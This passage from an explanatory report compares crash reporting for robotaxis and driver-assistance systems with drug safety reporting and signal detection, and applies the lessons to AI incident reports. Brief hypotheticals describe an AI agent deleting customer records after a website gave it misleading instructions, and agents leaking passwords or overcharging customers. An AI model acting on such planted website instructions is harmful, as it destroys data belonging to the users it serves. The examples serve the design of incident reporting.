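Robotaxi and human crash data also need the same definition of a crash. In about 41% of the collisions that Waymo reports, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mile per hour. Human crash data come from police records, and few people would call the police about such a minor collision. Waymo's main comparisons therefore use injuries and airbags, which are easier to identify in both sources. For serious injuries, Waymo requests the police report and uses the officer's severity rating, which is also the measure used in the human data. If the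 report doesn't arrive in time, Waymo marks the severity as unknown. The serious-injury category has only three crashes, so one or two missing reports could change the rate considerably.

NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes involving human drivers are never reported to police, so Waymo raises the human injury benchmark to compensate. It divides reported crashes by 0.68, which increases the count by about 47%. Without this correction, the expected number of injury crashes for human drivers would be about 696 instead of 1,024, and Waymo's reduction would still be 74%, rather than 82%. Waymo notes that underreporting varies from place to place and that it can't easily calculate an uncertainty interval for the national estimate. It doesn't correct the benchmarks for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably understates its advantage on those outcomes.

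The correction affects claims about absolute numbers more. In September 2026 Waymo announced that "at least 841 people" had avoided injury, based on 841 fewer injury crashes with at least one injured person in each. About 328 of those 841 crashes come from the adjustment for crashes that nobody reported to the police. "At least" accurately describes the number of people per crash, but not the estimate as a whole.

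A subtler mistake is to compare a rate that counts crashed vehicles with one that counts crashes. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, they have had one crash in 200 miles, but each vehicle has been in one crash in 100 miles. A robotaxi that travels 100 miles and hits someone else's car has the same record as either driver, but its rate looks twice as high when compared with one crash per 200 miles.

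Official statistics make it easy to confuse crashes per mile with crashed vehicles per mile. US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, which gives 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a human baseline of about 2.1 crashes per million miles. A robotaxi company's rate counts crashed vehicles, so comparing it with that baseline would make the robotaxis look nearly 1.8 times worse than they should.

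### When somebody else hits the robotaxi

Waymo counts a crash whether or not its car was to blame. Rear-end collisions, whichever vehicle was in front, make up 88 of its 183 injury crashes, but only about a sixth of the injury crashes expected from human drivers. In *Rise of the machines*, the technical version of the IIHS study, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often per mile than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often.

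A robotaxi's crash count should include crashes that another driver caused, because the human benchmark also includes vehicles that others hit. Removing these crashes from the robotaxi count alone would distort the comparison, and removing them from both counts would require judging fault in every case, often from a short narrative written by an interested party. A car can also influence how often others hit it, so a regulator should want to know if robotaxis were rear-ended more often than human drivers.

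Waymo excludes crashes in which nothing touched its vehicle from its crash rate, although some of them are reportable under the Order. Police databases don't count untouched vehicles, so the exclusion is needed for a fair comparison with human drivers. But the rate therefore omits crashes in which another driver swerves to avoid a robotaxi and hits something else. Regulators have to look for these crashes in the individual reports, because the data on human drivers contain nothing to compare them with.

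Counting insurance claims comes closer to a contribution rule. In a third-party liability claim, someone else makes a demand against a vehicle's insurer, alleging that the vehicle was responsible. Researchers led by the reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared these claims against Waymo's vehicles with those against human drivers from the same postal areas. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* reports that they found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims against Waymo's vehicles over 25.3 million miles.

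These reductions are somewhat larger than Waymo's 82% for injury crashes, as one would expect if robotaxis rarely cause crashes but can't prevent all the crashes that others cause. The outcomes and mileage differ, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure how much the choice of rule matters. Claims also depend on someone deciding to file one, and people may be more willing to claim against a large company than against another motorist.

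The Swiss Re study also tested whether Waymo's results simply reflected a newer fleet. Compared with vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were still 86% for property damage claims and 90% for injury claims. Together, the two sets of figures imply that newer cars have roughly 14% fewer property damage claims and 20% fewer injury claims than the average car, far too little to explain Waymo's results.

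### Can a company be trusted to study itself?

Most of this evidence comes from Waymo or its partners, and Waymo profits from a good result and chooses which outcomes to emphasise. In June 2025 it refocused its website on the most severe outcomes, according to its release notes (Waymo, 2025). The 7.1-million-mile paper had found a 55% reduction in police-reported crashes, compared with 80% for injuries. Severe outcomes are a reasonable focus because they matter more and are easier to match, but the change also favoured the larger reductions. The figures for minor crashes are still available to download.

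Waymo's strongest reply is that others can check its work. It publishes its miles by location, the federal report number and outcome category of each crash, and the human and robotaxi mileage for small areas of each city. A researcher can look up any crash in NHTSA's public data and see whether Waymo classified it correctly.

Waymo also follows the RAVE checklist, recommended practices for this kind of study that are being developed into an international standard. Following a checklist makes it harder for researchers to choose a favorable method after seeing the data. But the checklist provides only limited independent scrutiny, because its lead author also led the work on Waymo's human benchmarks, and Waymo's researchers assessed their own compliance.

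The IIHS study is better evidence because an outside group made the difficult judgments. Its researchers started with the automated-driving reports that Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and others filed from 2021 to 2024 and removed hundreds of redundant records. They then removed about a quarter of the total because the automation was off, the vehicle wasn't on a public road or no real crash had occurred. That left 736 crashes.

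Next they read the narratives and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They counted any crash in which an airbag deployed and generally left out those in which someone complained of pain but then drove away. Only 22% of the 736 crashes met this standard. Of these, 89 involved Waymo vehicles, 64 of them with no human driver.

Waymo had those 64 crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to Smart Cities Dive. Waymo's rate is 68% lower, with an interval of roughly 60% to 76% if chance is the only source of error. The researchers may also have misjudged which crashes were reportable, but they would have had to miss about 139 reportable crashes to bring Waymo up to the human rate. For injury crashes, IIHS found an 81% reduction, almost identical to Waymo's own figure.

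The results vary by city. Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 4% higher in Austin, where there were few crashes. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as police-reportable. If police there record fewer minor human crashes, the human rate is too low and Waymo looks worse than it should. This is plausible, since Waymo's own data show a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco, but the city figures alone can't confirm it.

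IIHS still relied on Waymo for the miles and for the crash reports. Overstated mileage would make Waymo's crash rate look lower in both studies, but Waymo would have to have overstated its miles more than fivefold to erase the reduction in injury crashes. Waymo would have to have hidden crashes on a similar scale to get the same effect, and NHTSA compares reports with police records and can impose fines. Small errors could easily go unnoticed, but errors large enough to reverse the result are very unlikely.

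Repeating the study will be difficult. Teoh and his colleagues call their method of reading and coding narratives "unsustainable" as fleets grow. If the reporting form recorded whether police attended and which vehicle struck the other, researchers would have much less reading and coding to do.

### Tesla's miles per crash

Tesla has for years published the average distance its customers drive per crash with driver assistance on, alongside figures for Teslas driven without it and for US drivers in general. These figures account for miles driven, but the groups differ in other ways that affect crashes, and Tesla's headline comparisons don't adjust for all of them.

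One difference is the type of road. Suppose every driver has one crash per million miles on motorways and four on city streets, and driver assistance has no effect. If 90% of assisted miles but only 30% of unassisted miles are on motorways, there are 1.3 crashes per million assisted miles and 3.1 per million unassisted miles. Even though the system prevents no crashes, the company could truthfully announce that its customers travel about 770,000 miles per crash with it on, compared with about 320,000 without it.

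Tesla's crash rate for assisted driving describes the driver and system together, because a person supervises the car and can prevent a crash that the system would have caused. Drivers may also switch the system off in difficult conditions, so the hardest miles are counted as unassisted. And a national average includes older cars with fewer safety features than a typical Tesla.

The definition of a crash can matter even more. Tesla's long-running quarterly reports counted crashes in which an airbag or similar restraint deployed, but based the national average on crashes reported to police. In Waymo's benchmark, human-driven cars have 1.06 crashes per million miles in which their own airbags deploy, while the IIHS rate for police-reported crashes in largely the same cities is 4.06. A company whose cars were only as safe as human drivers would therefore look nearly four times safer if it compared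 its airbag crashes with all police-reported human crashes.

Expressing results as miles per crash can also obscure how much a system reduces crashes. The RAVE checklist gives the example of one system that travels 1 million miles per crash against a benchmark of 750,000, and another that travels 500,000 against a benchmark of 250,000. Each travels 250,000 more miles per crash than its benchmark, but the first reduces crashes by 25% and the second by 50%, a difference that is obvious when the results are given as crashes per mile.

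*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* attributes Tesla's large number of federal driver-assistance reports to the size of its fleet rather than to higher risk per mile. Nobody can test this without comparable mileage data from other carmakers.

### What a record without deaths can prove

A company that has had no crashes of a certain kind can report a 100% reduction, however few miles it has driven. The rule of three shows how high the true rate could still be. If the true rate is *r* events per mile and events are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. At any rate above 3/*n*, the chance of seeing at least one event would have been more than 95%, so 3/*n* is the 95% upper limit on the true rate.

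Waymo reports 100% fewer serious-injury crashes in each of three cities:

| City | Million miles | Upper limit, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The Los Angeles record is good evidence of an improvement. Austin's is borderline, because a two-sided interval, which is slightly wider, would include the human rate. Atlanta's is compatible with Waymo being worse than human drivers. An early insurance study covering 3.8 million miles needs the same caution. It found zero bodily injury claims, and Waymo describes such claims as "completely eliminated", but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.79 per million miles. The 25.3-million-mile study found a 92% reduction.

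Deaths are much rarer than serious injuries, so measuring a fleet's death rate takes far more driving. A fleet must drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is below 1.09 per 100 million miles, roughly the low end of US rates over the past decade. Showing that it is below 1.34, the 2022 US rate that *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* cites, would take about 224 million miles without a death.

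Waymo's 271.3 million miles are close to the required 275 million, but that requirement assumes that nobody died in a crash involving its cars. One death would raise it to about 435 million miles, and two would raise it to about 578 million. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough to detect a statistically significant difference in deaths, so it doesn't publish a separate rate for them. The national rate is also a poor benchmark for a fleet on city streets, since it includes freeways and rural roads and counts people killed rather than vehicles involved.

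Even a very safe fleet could fail this test. If robotaxis had 80% fewer deaths per mile than the benchmark of 1.09 per 100 million miles, they would have only about a 55% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death. A regulator who required a death-free record over that distance would often reject a system with one-fifth the death rate of human drivers.

Waymo has tried to make up for the shortage of data with simulation. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver in turn with the Waymo system. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These simulations are useful evidence about familiar kinds of crash, but they can't reveal deaths that only an automated system would cause.

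### Who has to report mileage

California goes further than the federal government. It collects mileage from companies testing autonomous vehicles, and its Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi passenger services, publishes quarterly data on their rides and miles. Using the data for the third quarter of 2026, Hubbard (2026) found in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo drove nearly half of its miles in the state without a passenger.

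Miles driven empty can lower a robotaxi's injury rate because nobody is inside to be hurt, whereas a human-driven car always has at least one person in it. Waymo replies that its injury count includes people outside its vehicles and that its airbags open whether or not anyone is inside. The reduction is 82% for both airbag crashes and injuries, which suggests that empty seats aren't the main reason for the lower injury rate. Separate totals for occupied and empty miles would let analysts test this directly.

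Even with state data, robotaxi crash rates are difficult to compare accurately across the country. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that IIHS blames the patchwork of rules. IIHS identified 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles and 10 involving Zoox vehicles but couldn't calculate a rate for either company. Voluntary disclosure also biases the published rates, because companies with poor crash rates have the least reason to publish their miles. Waymo's results therefore can't be assumed to represent the industry.

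*Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares types of crash, which doesn't require the missing mileage. It can therefore include every company that files reports, but it can't produce a crash rate. One of its techniques, quasi-induced exposure, roughly estimates how much a fleet's vehicles were on the road from the crashes in which they were hit through no fault of their own. A fleet that often hits others but is rarely hit is probably causing more than its share of crashes.

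In the IIHS figures, Waymo's cars rear-ended others at 9% of the human rate and were rear-ended at 60% of it. Using the rate at which they were rear-ended as a substitute for miles would put their rate of hitting others at 15% of the human rate, an 85% reduction instead of the true 91%. The method still finds a reduction here, but it assumes that a vehicle's own behaviour doesn't affect how often others hit it, which appears to be wrong for Waymo.

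## Drug safety reports: judging whether one medicine caused one harm

Companies can report most crashes without deciding what caused them, because a collision is easy to recognise. Harm from a medicine is harder to recognise, because people who take medicines are often ill already, and some would have had a heart attack or a seizure without the drug. A rule based only on whether the patient was taking the drug would require drug companies to report almost every illness their patients had.

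Drug regulators therefore ask companies to report when there is some suspicion of a link, and experts judge the cause later, if at all. The European Medicines Agency's edition of an international guideline, *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), distinguishes adverse events from adverse drug reactions. An adverse event is any unwelcome medical occurrence in a patient who has taken a medicine, whatever caused it. An adverse drug reaction is an event for which a causal link is "at least a reasonable possibility". A presence rule would collect all adverse events, and a contribution rule only the suspected reactions among them.

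### Clinical trials: "reasonable possibility"

eCFR's *IND safety reporting*, the online text of the US rule for drug trials (21 CFR 312.32), applies to the sponsor, the company or institution responsible for a trial. The sponsor must send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a rapid report of any adverse event that is serious, unexpected and suspected. Serious events include death, hospital admission, lasting incapacity and birth defects. An event is unexpected if the trial's brochure of known risks doesn't list it, or lists only a milder or vaguer form. It is suspected if there is a "reasonable possibility" that the drug caused it, which the rule defines as "evidence to suggest a causal relationship".

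The evidence needed for a report depends on how common the event is. Suppose 2,000 people over 70 join a trial of an arthritis drug, half taking the drug and half a placebo. One case of Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a rare and dangerous skin reaction with a strong known link to drugs, is enough for a report. One ruptured tendon is also enough, because although drugs seldom cause it, it is rare among the participants. One heart attack is not enough, because people of that age have heart attacks anyway. But the sponsor has to compare the two groups, and would have to report 30 heart attacks on the drug against 12 on placebo. The involvement rule therefore includes the background rate, whereas in crash reporting analysts apply it to the counts afterwards.

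The sponsor has 15 days to report an event after deciding that it qualifies. If the event is fatal or life-threatening, the sponsor has seven days from first receiving the information, so a slow internal review can't postpone the deadline. Under the rule, a sponsor who files a report need not admit that the drug caused the harm, and may deny it.

In the US, the sponsor of a drug trial judges whether the drug caused the harm. FDA's *Sponsor Responsibilities* (2021), a draft the agency finalised in December 2025, contrasts this with an older international guideline, under which the opinion of either the sponsor or the investigator (the doctor running the trial at one site) is enough. The sponsor can see data from every site, which an individual investigator can't, but it also has the most to lose from a finding against the drug.

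In practice, sponsors have tended to report too much. Mezher (2016), in *Drug Safety Reports Still Uninformative, FDA Officials Say*, describes a review of 160 rapid reports from 2015, of which 86% were uninformative or didn't meet the criteria. More than half concerned side effects that the brochure or label already listed. Only 38 met all three criteria, and 16 of those described events that the reviewers would have anticipated in such patients, which leaves 22 useful reports. The FDA had rewritten the rule in 2010 partly to reduce uninformative reports, but its cancer office, which had been receiving nearly 18,000 rapid reports a year, then received slightly more. The reviewers blamed liability risks, differences between countries' rules and unclear thresholds for reporting on groups of cases. A contribution rule can therefore lead to over-reporting, rather than the under-reporting its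 critics expect, if companies fear being accused of concealment more than they fear a high count.

### After approval: a report implies suspicion

Once a drug is on the market, the threshold depends on how the company learns of the harm. The international guideline took effect in the EU in March 2026, and FDA issued it as final US guidance the same month, under the title *E2D(R1) Post-Approval Safety Data* (2026). Under the guideline, a report is spontaneous if a patient or health professional sends it unprompted. Such a report counts as a suspected reaction even if the sender says nothing about the cause, and the company can't withhold it on the grounds that it doubts the drug caused the harm.

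A solicited report comes from an organised programme, such as one in which nurses regularly phone patients. The company passes it on only if the company or the person reporting sees at least a reasonable possibility that the drug caused the harm. Suppose a woman taking an arthritis drug is hospitalised with pancreatitis. If she phones the manufacturer to report it, the drug is automatically treated as a suspected cause. If she mentions it during a nurse's scheduled call, someone must first judge whether the drug may have caused it. The difference makes sense because few people contact a drug company about an illness unless they wonder whether the drug caused it, while a nurse who phones every patient will also hear about illnesses that nobody links to the drug.

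People also send spontaneous reports after a news story or lawsuit, so publicity can raise the count without any change in the drug's safety.

A valid report needs only four elements:

- an identifiable patient
- an identifiable reporter
- at least one suspect medicine
- at least one adverse event or other reportable observation, such as an overdose

"Identifiable" means there is evidence of a real person. A patient's age or sex is enough, and the reporter can remain anonymous, but a social media username alone is not enough. A statement that "twenty patients" had seizures is also not enough until the company can connect a seizure to a specific patient. If an element is missing, the company should try to obtain it. For events that are serious and unexpected, the 15-day limit starts when any employee or contractor has enough information to establish all four elements. Some countries also require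 reports of near misses, such as a wrong dose that a pharmacist catches in time, and the guideline does not require a patient for these reports.

Drug companies also have some duty to look for harm, unlike US carmakers under the crash reporting Order. They should regularly screen the websites they run, but they needn't search other people's platforms. Some countries also require them to search the scientific literature. If an article names only a drug's active ingredient, a company must presume the product was its own unless it can rule that out. A similar presumption could help with AI, since a user who complains about an app may not know whose model it runs on.

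### The WHO-UMC categories

The four elements do not include proof that the medicine caused the harm. Assessors at a company, hospital or regulator can judge that later. Mouton, Mehta and colleagues (2017), in *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods*, cite a review that found 34 methods for doing so.

One of the most common is the WHO-UMC system, named after the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, a Swedish institute that analyses drug safety reports from around the world. The assessor weighs the evidence as a whole and chooses one of six categories. In outline, they are:

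| Category | Typical evidence |
|---|---|
| Certain | Timing fits, nothing else explains the harm, it eased on withdrawal and returned on re-exposure |
| Probable or likely | Timing fits, other causes are unlikely, and the harm eased on withdrawal |
| Possible | Timing fits, but something else could explain the harm or withdrawal is unclear |
| Unlikely | Timing makes a link improbable, or another explanation is plausible |
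| Conditional or unclassified | Assessors are waiting for more information |
| Unassessable or unclassifiable | Information is missing or contradictory, and nobody can supply it |

Few cases reach the top category, "certain", because doctors rarely give a patient a drug again after it seems to have caused serious harm. Ha, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality*, found that only 0.4% of nearly 1.5 million US case reports from 2024 recorded the harm returning when the patient took the drug again. A law that made companies report only cases rated "certain" would miss almost every case.

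### The Naranjo scale, with one case scored

The Naranjo scale, published in 1981, replaces overall judgment with the total score from ten questions. LiverTox, a US government reference work on liver injury caused by drugs, reproduces it with instructions. The drug counts as a definite cause of the harm at 9 points or more, a probable cause at 5 to 8, a possible cause at 1 to 4, and a doubtful cause at 0 or less.

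In an invented case, a 62-year-old man has taken a diabetes drug for six years. He starts a new gout drug, and five days later an antibiotic. Three days after that, a nurse records a rash across his back. His doctor stops the gout drug, and the rash clears within five days, although he is still taking the antibiotic. Rash is a listed side effect of the gout drug and the antibiotic, but not of the diabetes drug. The gout drug scores as follows:

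| Question | Yes | No | Answer for the gout drug | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Do earlier conclusive reports describe this reaction? | +1 | 0 | Yes, the label lists it | +1 |
| 2. Did the harm appear after the patient took the drug? | +2 | −1 | Yes | +2 |
| 3. Did it improve on withdrawal, or with a specific antidote? | +1 | 0 | Yes | +1 |
| 4. Did it return on re-exposure? | +2 | −1 | Not tried | 0 |
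| 5. Could another cause alone have produced it? | −1 | +2 | Yes, the antibiotic | −1 |
| 6. Did it return with a placebo? | −1 | +1 | Not tried | 0 |
| 7. Did tests find a toxic level of the drug? | +1 | 0 | Not tested | 0 |
| 8. Did its severity follow the dose? | +1 | 0 | Dose unchanged | 0 |
| 9. Had the patient reacted to a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 | No | 0 |
| 10. Does objective evidence confirm the harm? | +1 | 0 | Yes, the nurse saw it | +1 |
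| Total | | | Possible | 4 |

The result depends heavily on question 5. Another assessor might rule out the antibiotic because the rash cleared while the man was still taking it. If that assessor also excluded every other cause, the score for that question would change from −1 to +2, and the total would rise to 7, or "probable". If the rash also returned on re-exposure to the suspected medicine, the total would be 9, or "definite".

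Assessors score each suspected drug separately and normally blame the one with the highest total. The antibiotic scores 3, only one point less than the gout drug, because question 3 takes no points away when a harm clears up without the drug being withdrawn. Even the diabetes drug scores 2, making it a "possible" cause. It earns two points for timing because the rash appeared after the first dose, even though the patient took that dose six years earlier. The scale has no involvement window, and LiverTox criticises it for giving no weight to how long a reaction took to appear.

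### How often assessors agree

Researchers usually measure agreement with a statistic called kappa, which is 1 if assessors always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance. In the original study of the Naranjo scale, kappa between pairs of assessors was 0.21 to 0.37 with unaided judgment and 0.69 to 0.86 with the scale. Mouton and colleagues cite two later studies that found no such improvement. LiverTox describes a Spanish study in which two reviewers assessed 225 suspected liver injuries. They agreed on 45% of cases using the Naranjo scale (kappa 0.17) and 72% using RUCAM, a method designed for the liver (kappa 0.71). Questions specific to one kind of harm seem to improve agreement considerably.

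A more structured method doesn't guarantee more agreement between assessors. Mouton and colleagues compared the WHO-UMC system with the Liverpool tool, a flowchart based on the Naranjo scale. Four assessors judged 48 pairs of a drug and a harm from South African hospitals, with two using each method on each pair. The two assessors chose the same category for 34 pairs with the WHO-UMC system (kappa 0.61) but only 22 with the flowchart (kappa 0.27). The flowchart's developers had reported a kappa of 0.60 for hospital cases, but they knew the tool better. The sample was small and the confidence intervals are wide, although the difference in exact agreement was statistically significant.

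The assessors disagreed most about alternative causes and supporting evidence, which require judgment. The two clinicians were more willing than the two pharmacists to rule out the patient's underlying disease. Whichever method they used, one assessor tended to choose "probable", another "possible" and a third "unlikely". If these three worked for different companies and the law required reports only of probable cases, the companies would file different numbers of reports about identical events.

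Practice can reduce the disagreement. In the study by Ha and colleagues, three experts missed their agreement target in a first trial using the WHO-UMC system. After discussing their differences, they reached a kappa of 0.76 on 337 drug assessments. But assessors who learn to agree can still all be wrong, and few companies would train their staff together with a competitor's.

Drug regulators can tolerate this disagreement because they rarely act on one case. According to Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Clinical assessment*, identifying a signal typically takes more than one report, and the centre uses different criteria to judge a series of cases. Because a report requires only suspicion, cases can accumulate even when assessors would disagree about each one.

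### Suspect drugs, other drugs and interactions

Patients often take several medicines, so the forms record a role for each. The FDA's database has codes for the primary suspect, secondary suspects, interacting drugs and concomitant drugs, which the patient was taking but the reporter doesn't suspect. In the invented case, the doctor might list the gout drug as the primary suspect, the antibiotic as a secondary suspect and the diabetes drug as concomitant. If the doctor thought the gout drug and the antibiotic caused the rash only in combination, both would be interacting drugs. The international guideline treats every interacting drug as a suspect, so neither manufacturer can avoid reporting by pointing to the other's product.

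The person filing the report often gets these roles wrong. In *Expert-referenced evaluation of large language models for primary suspect drug identification* (2026), Jung, Kim and colleagues hid the role codes in 50 US reports and asked three experts to assess every drug. In the 45 cases that the experts could assess, the reported primary suspect was among their leading suspects 78% of the time. The experts chose more than one leading suspect in 28 of the 45, so a form with room for only one cause would have lost information in those cases. The researchers deliberately included many patients who were taking many drugs, so typical reports are probably easier to judge than these.

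AI incident reports need the same flexibility. An AI agent might delete a customer's records because a website gave it misleading instructions and a faulty backup tool wrongly showed that copies existed. A form could list the agent, the website and the tool as interacting, and list an email program that was merely open at the time as concomitant. Analysts could later search for harms that occur only with a particular combination.

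### Which criteria work for software

Software's clearest advantage over drugs is that its actions can be timed precisely. In the study by Jung and colleagues, the experts could not assess five cases because every drug's recorded start date fell after the harm. Those dates were all the first of the month, so the exact day was probably unknown. An AI agent's logs can show to the second when it sent an order or deleted a file, but they may not show when the harm began, for instance if nobody missed the file for three months. Logs also help only if they cover the right period, as Ford's two-second crash recordings showed.

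Withdrawing a drug or an AI system helps identify the cause of a harm that keeps recurring. If an AI agent overcharges customers every day and the errors stop when its operator switches it off, the agent probably caused them. But switching it off doesn't help show whether it caused a single payment to the wrong account. Drug assessors face the same problem with fatal cases, and Mouton's assessors were unsure how to proceed with the flowchart when a patient had died.

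Re-exposure is rare in medicine but could become routine for AI incidents, because an operator can give an agent the same task again in an isolated copy of its environment without putting anyone at risk. But the provider may have updated the model since the incident, and the websites the agent used may have changed. To repeat the task under the same conditions, the provider would have to keep the old version of the model and a record of every input the agent received.

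Even then, the agent might behave differently. Ha and colleagues gave several language models the same drug cases five times, on a setting meant to minimise randomness, and the answers still varied between runs. If an agent makes a particular mistake in 2% of attempts, a single replay will miss it 98% of the time, and 100 replays will all miss it about 13% of the time. It takes 149 replays to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The Naranjo scale subtracts a point when a harm doesn't return on re-exposure, but one clean replay is far too little evidence to do the same for an agent. A replay that reproduces the mistake shows that the agent can produce the output, but not that the output caused the harm.

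The question about alternative causes is the hardest to apply to AI, because a person often makes a decision after the system produces its output and before the harm occurs. Suppose the hospital agent in the insulin example ordered only a tenth of what the ward needed, and a pharmacist approved the order without noticing the error. Counting the approval as an alternative cause would lower the causation score of every supervised system, and a provider could improve its record by adding an "approve" button.

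Drug safety practice suggests a better approach. Question 5 is whether something else could have caused the harm on its own, and the pharmacist's approval could not have caused it without the faulty order. Under LiverTox's instructions, a factor that only makes a patient more susceptible is not an alternative cause, and a hurried pharmacist is comparable to such a factor. A harmful reaction also remains reportable under the international guideline when it follows misuse or a medication error, so a human mistake doesn't remove the drug from the report.

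A case is harder to judge if the pharmacist had already planned to order the same amount, because the agent's output preceded the harm but may have changed nothing. Engineers can replay the agent without its faulty suggestion, but that doesn't show what the pharmacist would have ordered, and the logs record only that she clicked "approve".

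## Drug safety statistics: finding signals with and without exposure data

Experts often disagree about whether a medicine caused one patient's harm, so drug regulators look for patterns across thousands of reports. Comparing reports across drugs can show that people report a harm unusually often for one drug, even if nobody knows how many people take it. Analysts also need exposure data to estimate how often the harm occurs and whether it would have occurred without the drug.

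### Comparing reports with other reports

Suppose a database holds 100,000 reports, and 1,000 of them name a particular drug.

| | Reports naming the harm | Other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 200 | 98,800 | 99,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is the share of the drug's reports that name the harm, divided by the same share for all other drugs:

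**PRR = (30 ÷ 1,000) ÷ (200 ÷ 99,000) ≈ 14.9**

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares odds instead of shares, dividing the reports that name the harm by those that don't:

**ROR = (30 ÷ 970) ÷ (200 ÷ 98,800) ≈ 15.3**

The two ratios are close whenever the harm makes up a small share of all reports. *Infectious Complications and Toxicities of the Teclistamab Plus Daratumumab Combination* gives the usual formula for the 95% interval. With that formula, the interval for this ROR is 10.4 to 22.5.

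Neither ratio requires exposure data. A drug that sells ten times as much should attract roughly ten times as many reports of every kind, which leaves the shares unchanged. But a PRR of 14.9 doesn't mean that the drug's users are 14.9 times as likely to suffer the harm. The drug may cause the harm often, or it may have so few other side effects that this one makes up a large share of its reports.

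Analysts call a result a signal if it passes a threshold, but they use different thresholds. The teclistamab study required at least three reports and an ROR whose interval lay wholly above 1. *Real-World Data on Severe Cutaneous Adverse Reactions to Drugs* also required a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared statistic of at least 4, which measures how far the table departs from what chance would produce. The invented drug easily passes both tests, but a weaker association can pass only one.

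### Shrinking small counts

A ratio based on very few reports can be enormous by chance. *Multivariate generalized mixed-effects models for screening multiple adverse drug reactions* gives a formula analysts use to calculate how many reports should name both a drug and a harm if the two are unrelated. They multiply the number of reports naming the drug by the number naming the harm, then divide by the total number of reports. For the drug in the table, that is 1,000 × 230 ÷ 100,000, or 2.3 expected reports, so the 30 observed are 13 times as many as expected. For a rare drug and a rare harm, the expected number might be 0.01, and a single report would then be 100 times as many as expected. A large database has so many pairs of drugs and harms that some of these coincidences are bound to occur.

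Bayesian methods deal with this by first assuming that the drug and the harm are unrelated, then moving away from that assumption only as reports accumulate. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre uses a measure called the information component, which in effect adds 0.5 to both the observed and the expected count before dividing observed by expected. The ratio of 100 shrinks to 1.5 ÷ 0.51, or about 2.9, while the ratio of 13 shrinks only to 30.5 ÷ 2.8, or about 10.9. The centre then takes the logarithm to base 2, so 0 means as many reports as expected and each additional point means twice as many. A drug and harm pair counts as a signal if the lower end of the information component's 95% interval is above 0. Other Bayesian methods use the whole database to estimate how strongly to shrink each ratio.

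Liraglutide, a drug for diabetes and weight loss, shows why this is needed. *Comparative pharmacovigilance analysis of suicidality-related adverse events* found an ROR of 18.1 for completed suicide in the FDA's database, based on very few cases and with an interval from 7 to 47. *Disproportionality Analysis From World Health Organization Data on Semaglutide, Liraglutide, and Suicidality* (Schoretsanitis, Weiler and colleagues, 2024) found an ROR of 0.18 for the same drug and outcome, based on 19 cases. The databases and methods differ, but a hundredfold gap is a good reason not to treat either number as a measure of risk.

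### Publicity, masking and harms that every product shares

If a news story prompts 30 more people to report the harm in the example, the drug has 60 such reports out of 1,030, and its PRR almost doubles to 28.8. Publicity distorts the PRR in this way when it draws attention to a specific harm. A story that made people twice as likely to report every side effect of the drug would leave the PRR unchanged. Analysts can check for this distortion by looking separately at reports that arrived before the story.

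A heavily reported harm can also hide one with fewer reports, an effect called masking. Suppose the drug often causes nausea and receives 9,000 additional reports about it. The 30 reports of the serious harm then make up only 0.3% of the drug's total, and the PRR falls from 14.9 to 1.5. Masking could easily affect AI reporting, where thousands of complaints about wrong answers might hide a few dozen about deleted files.

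Other products can also cause masking. If a different drug has 2,000 reports of the same serious harm, the share for all other drugs rises to about 2.2%, and the PRR of the original drug falls to 1.4. Analysts can repeat the calculation without the dominant harm or drug, or choose a narrower comparison group. Schoretsanitis and colleagues found an ROR of 1.45 for suicidal thoughts with semaglutide, another diabetes and weight-loss drug, when they compared it with every drug in the database. The ROR rose to between 3.9 and 5.6 when they compared semaglutide with three other drugs for diabetes or obesity. Part of the difference is probably because the full database includes psychiatric drugs, whose users are already more likely to have suicidal thoughts.

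A ratio below 1 isn't evidence of protection either. Semaglutide's ROR for completed suicide was 0.10, but that may be because its other side effects make up more of its reports. The comparison group also includes drugs that people take in overdoses.

If the harm makes up 3% of reports for every drug, every drug has a PRR of 1 and none produces a signal, however many people are hurt. The same would be true if every AI agent leaked passwords equally often. To find a harm that all the products share, a regulator has to compare their users with people who use none of them.

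### How many reactions go unreported

Most drug reactions never reach a regulator. *Why are there deadly drugs?* cites a review of 37 studies from 12 countries in which the median underreporting rate was 94%, or about 17 cases for each one reported.

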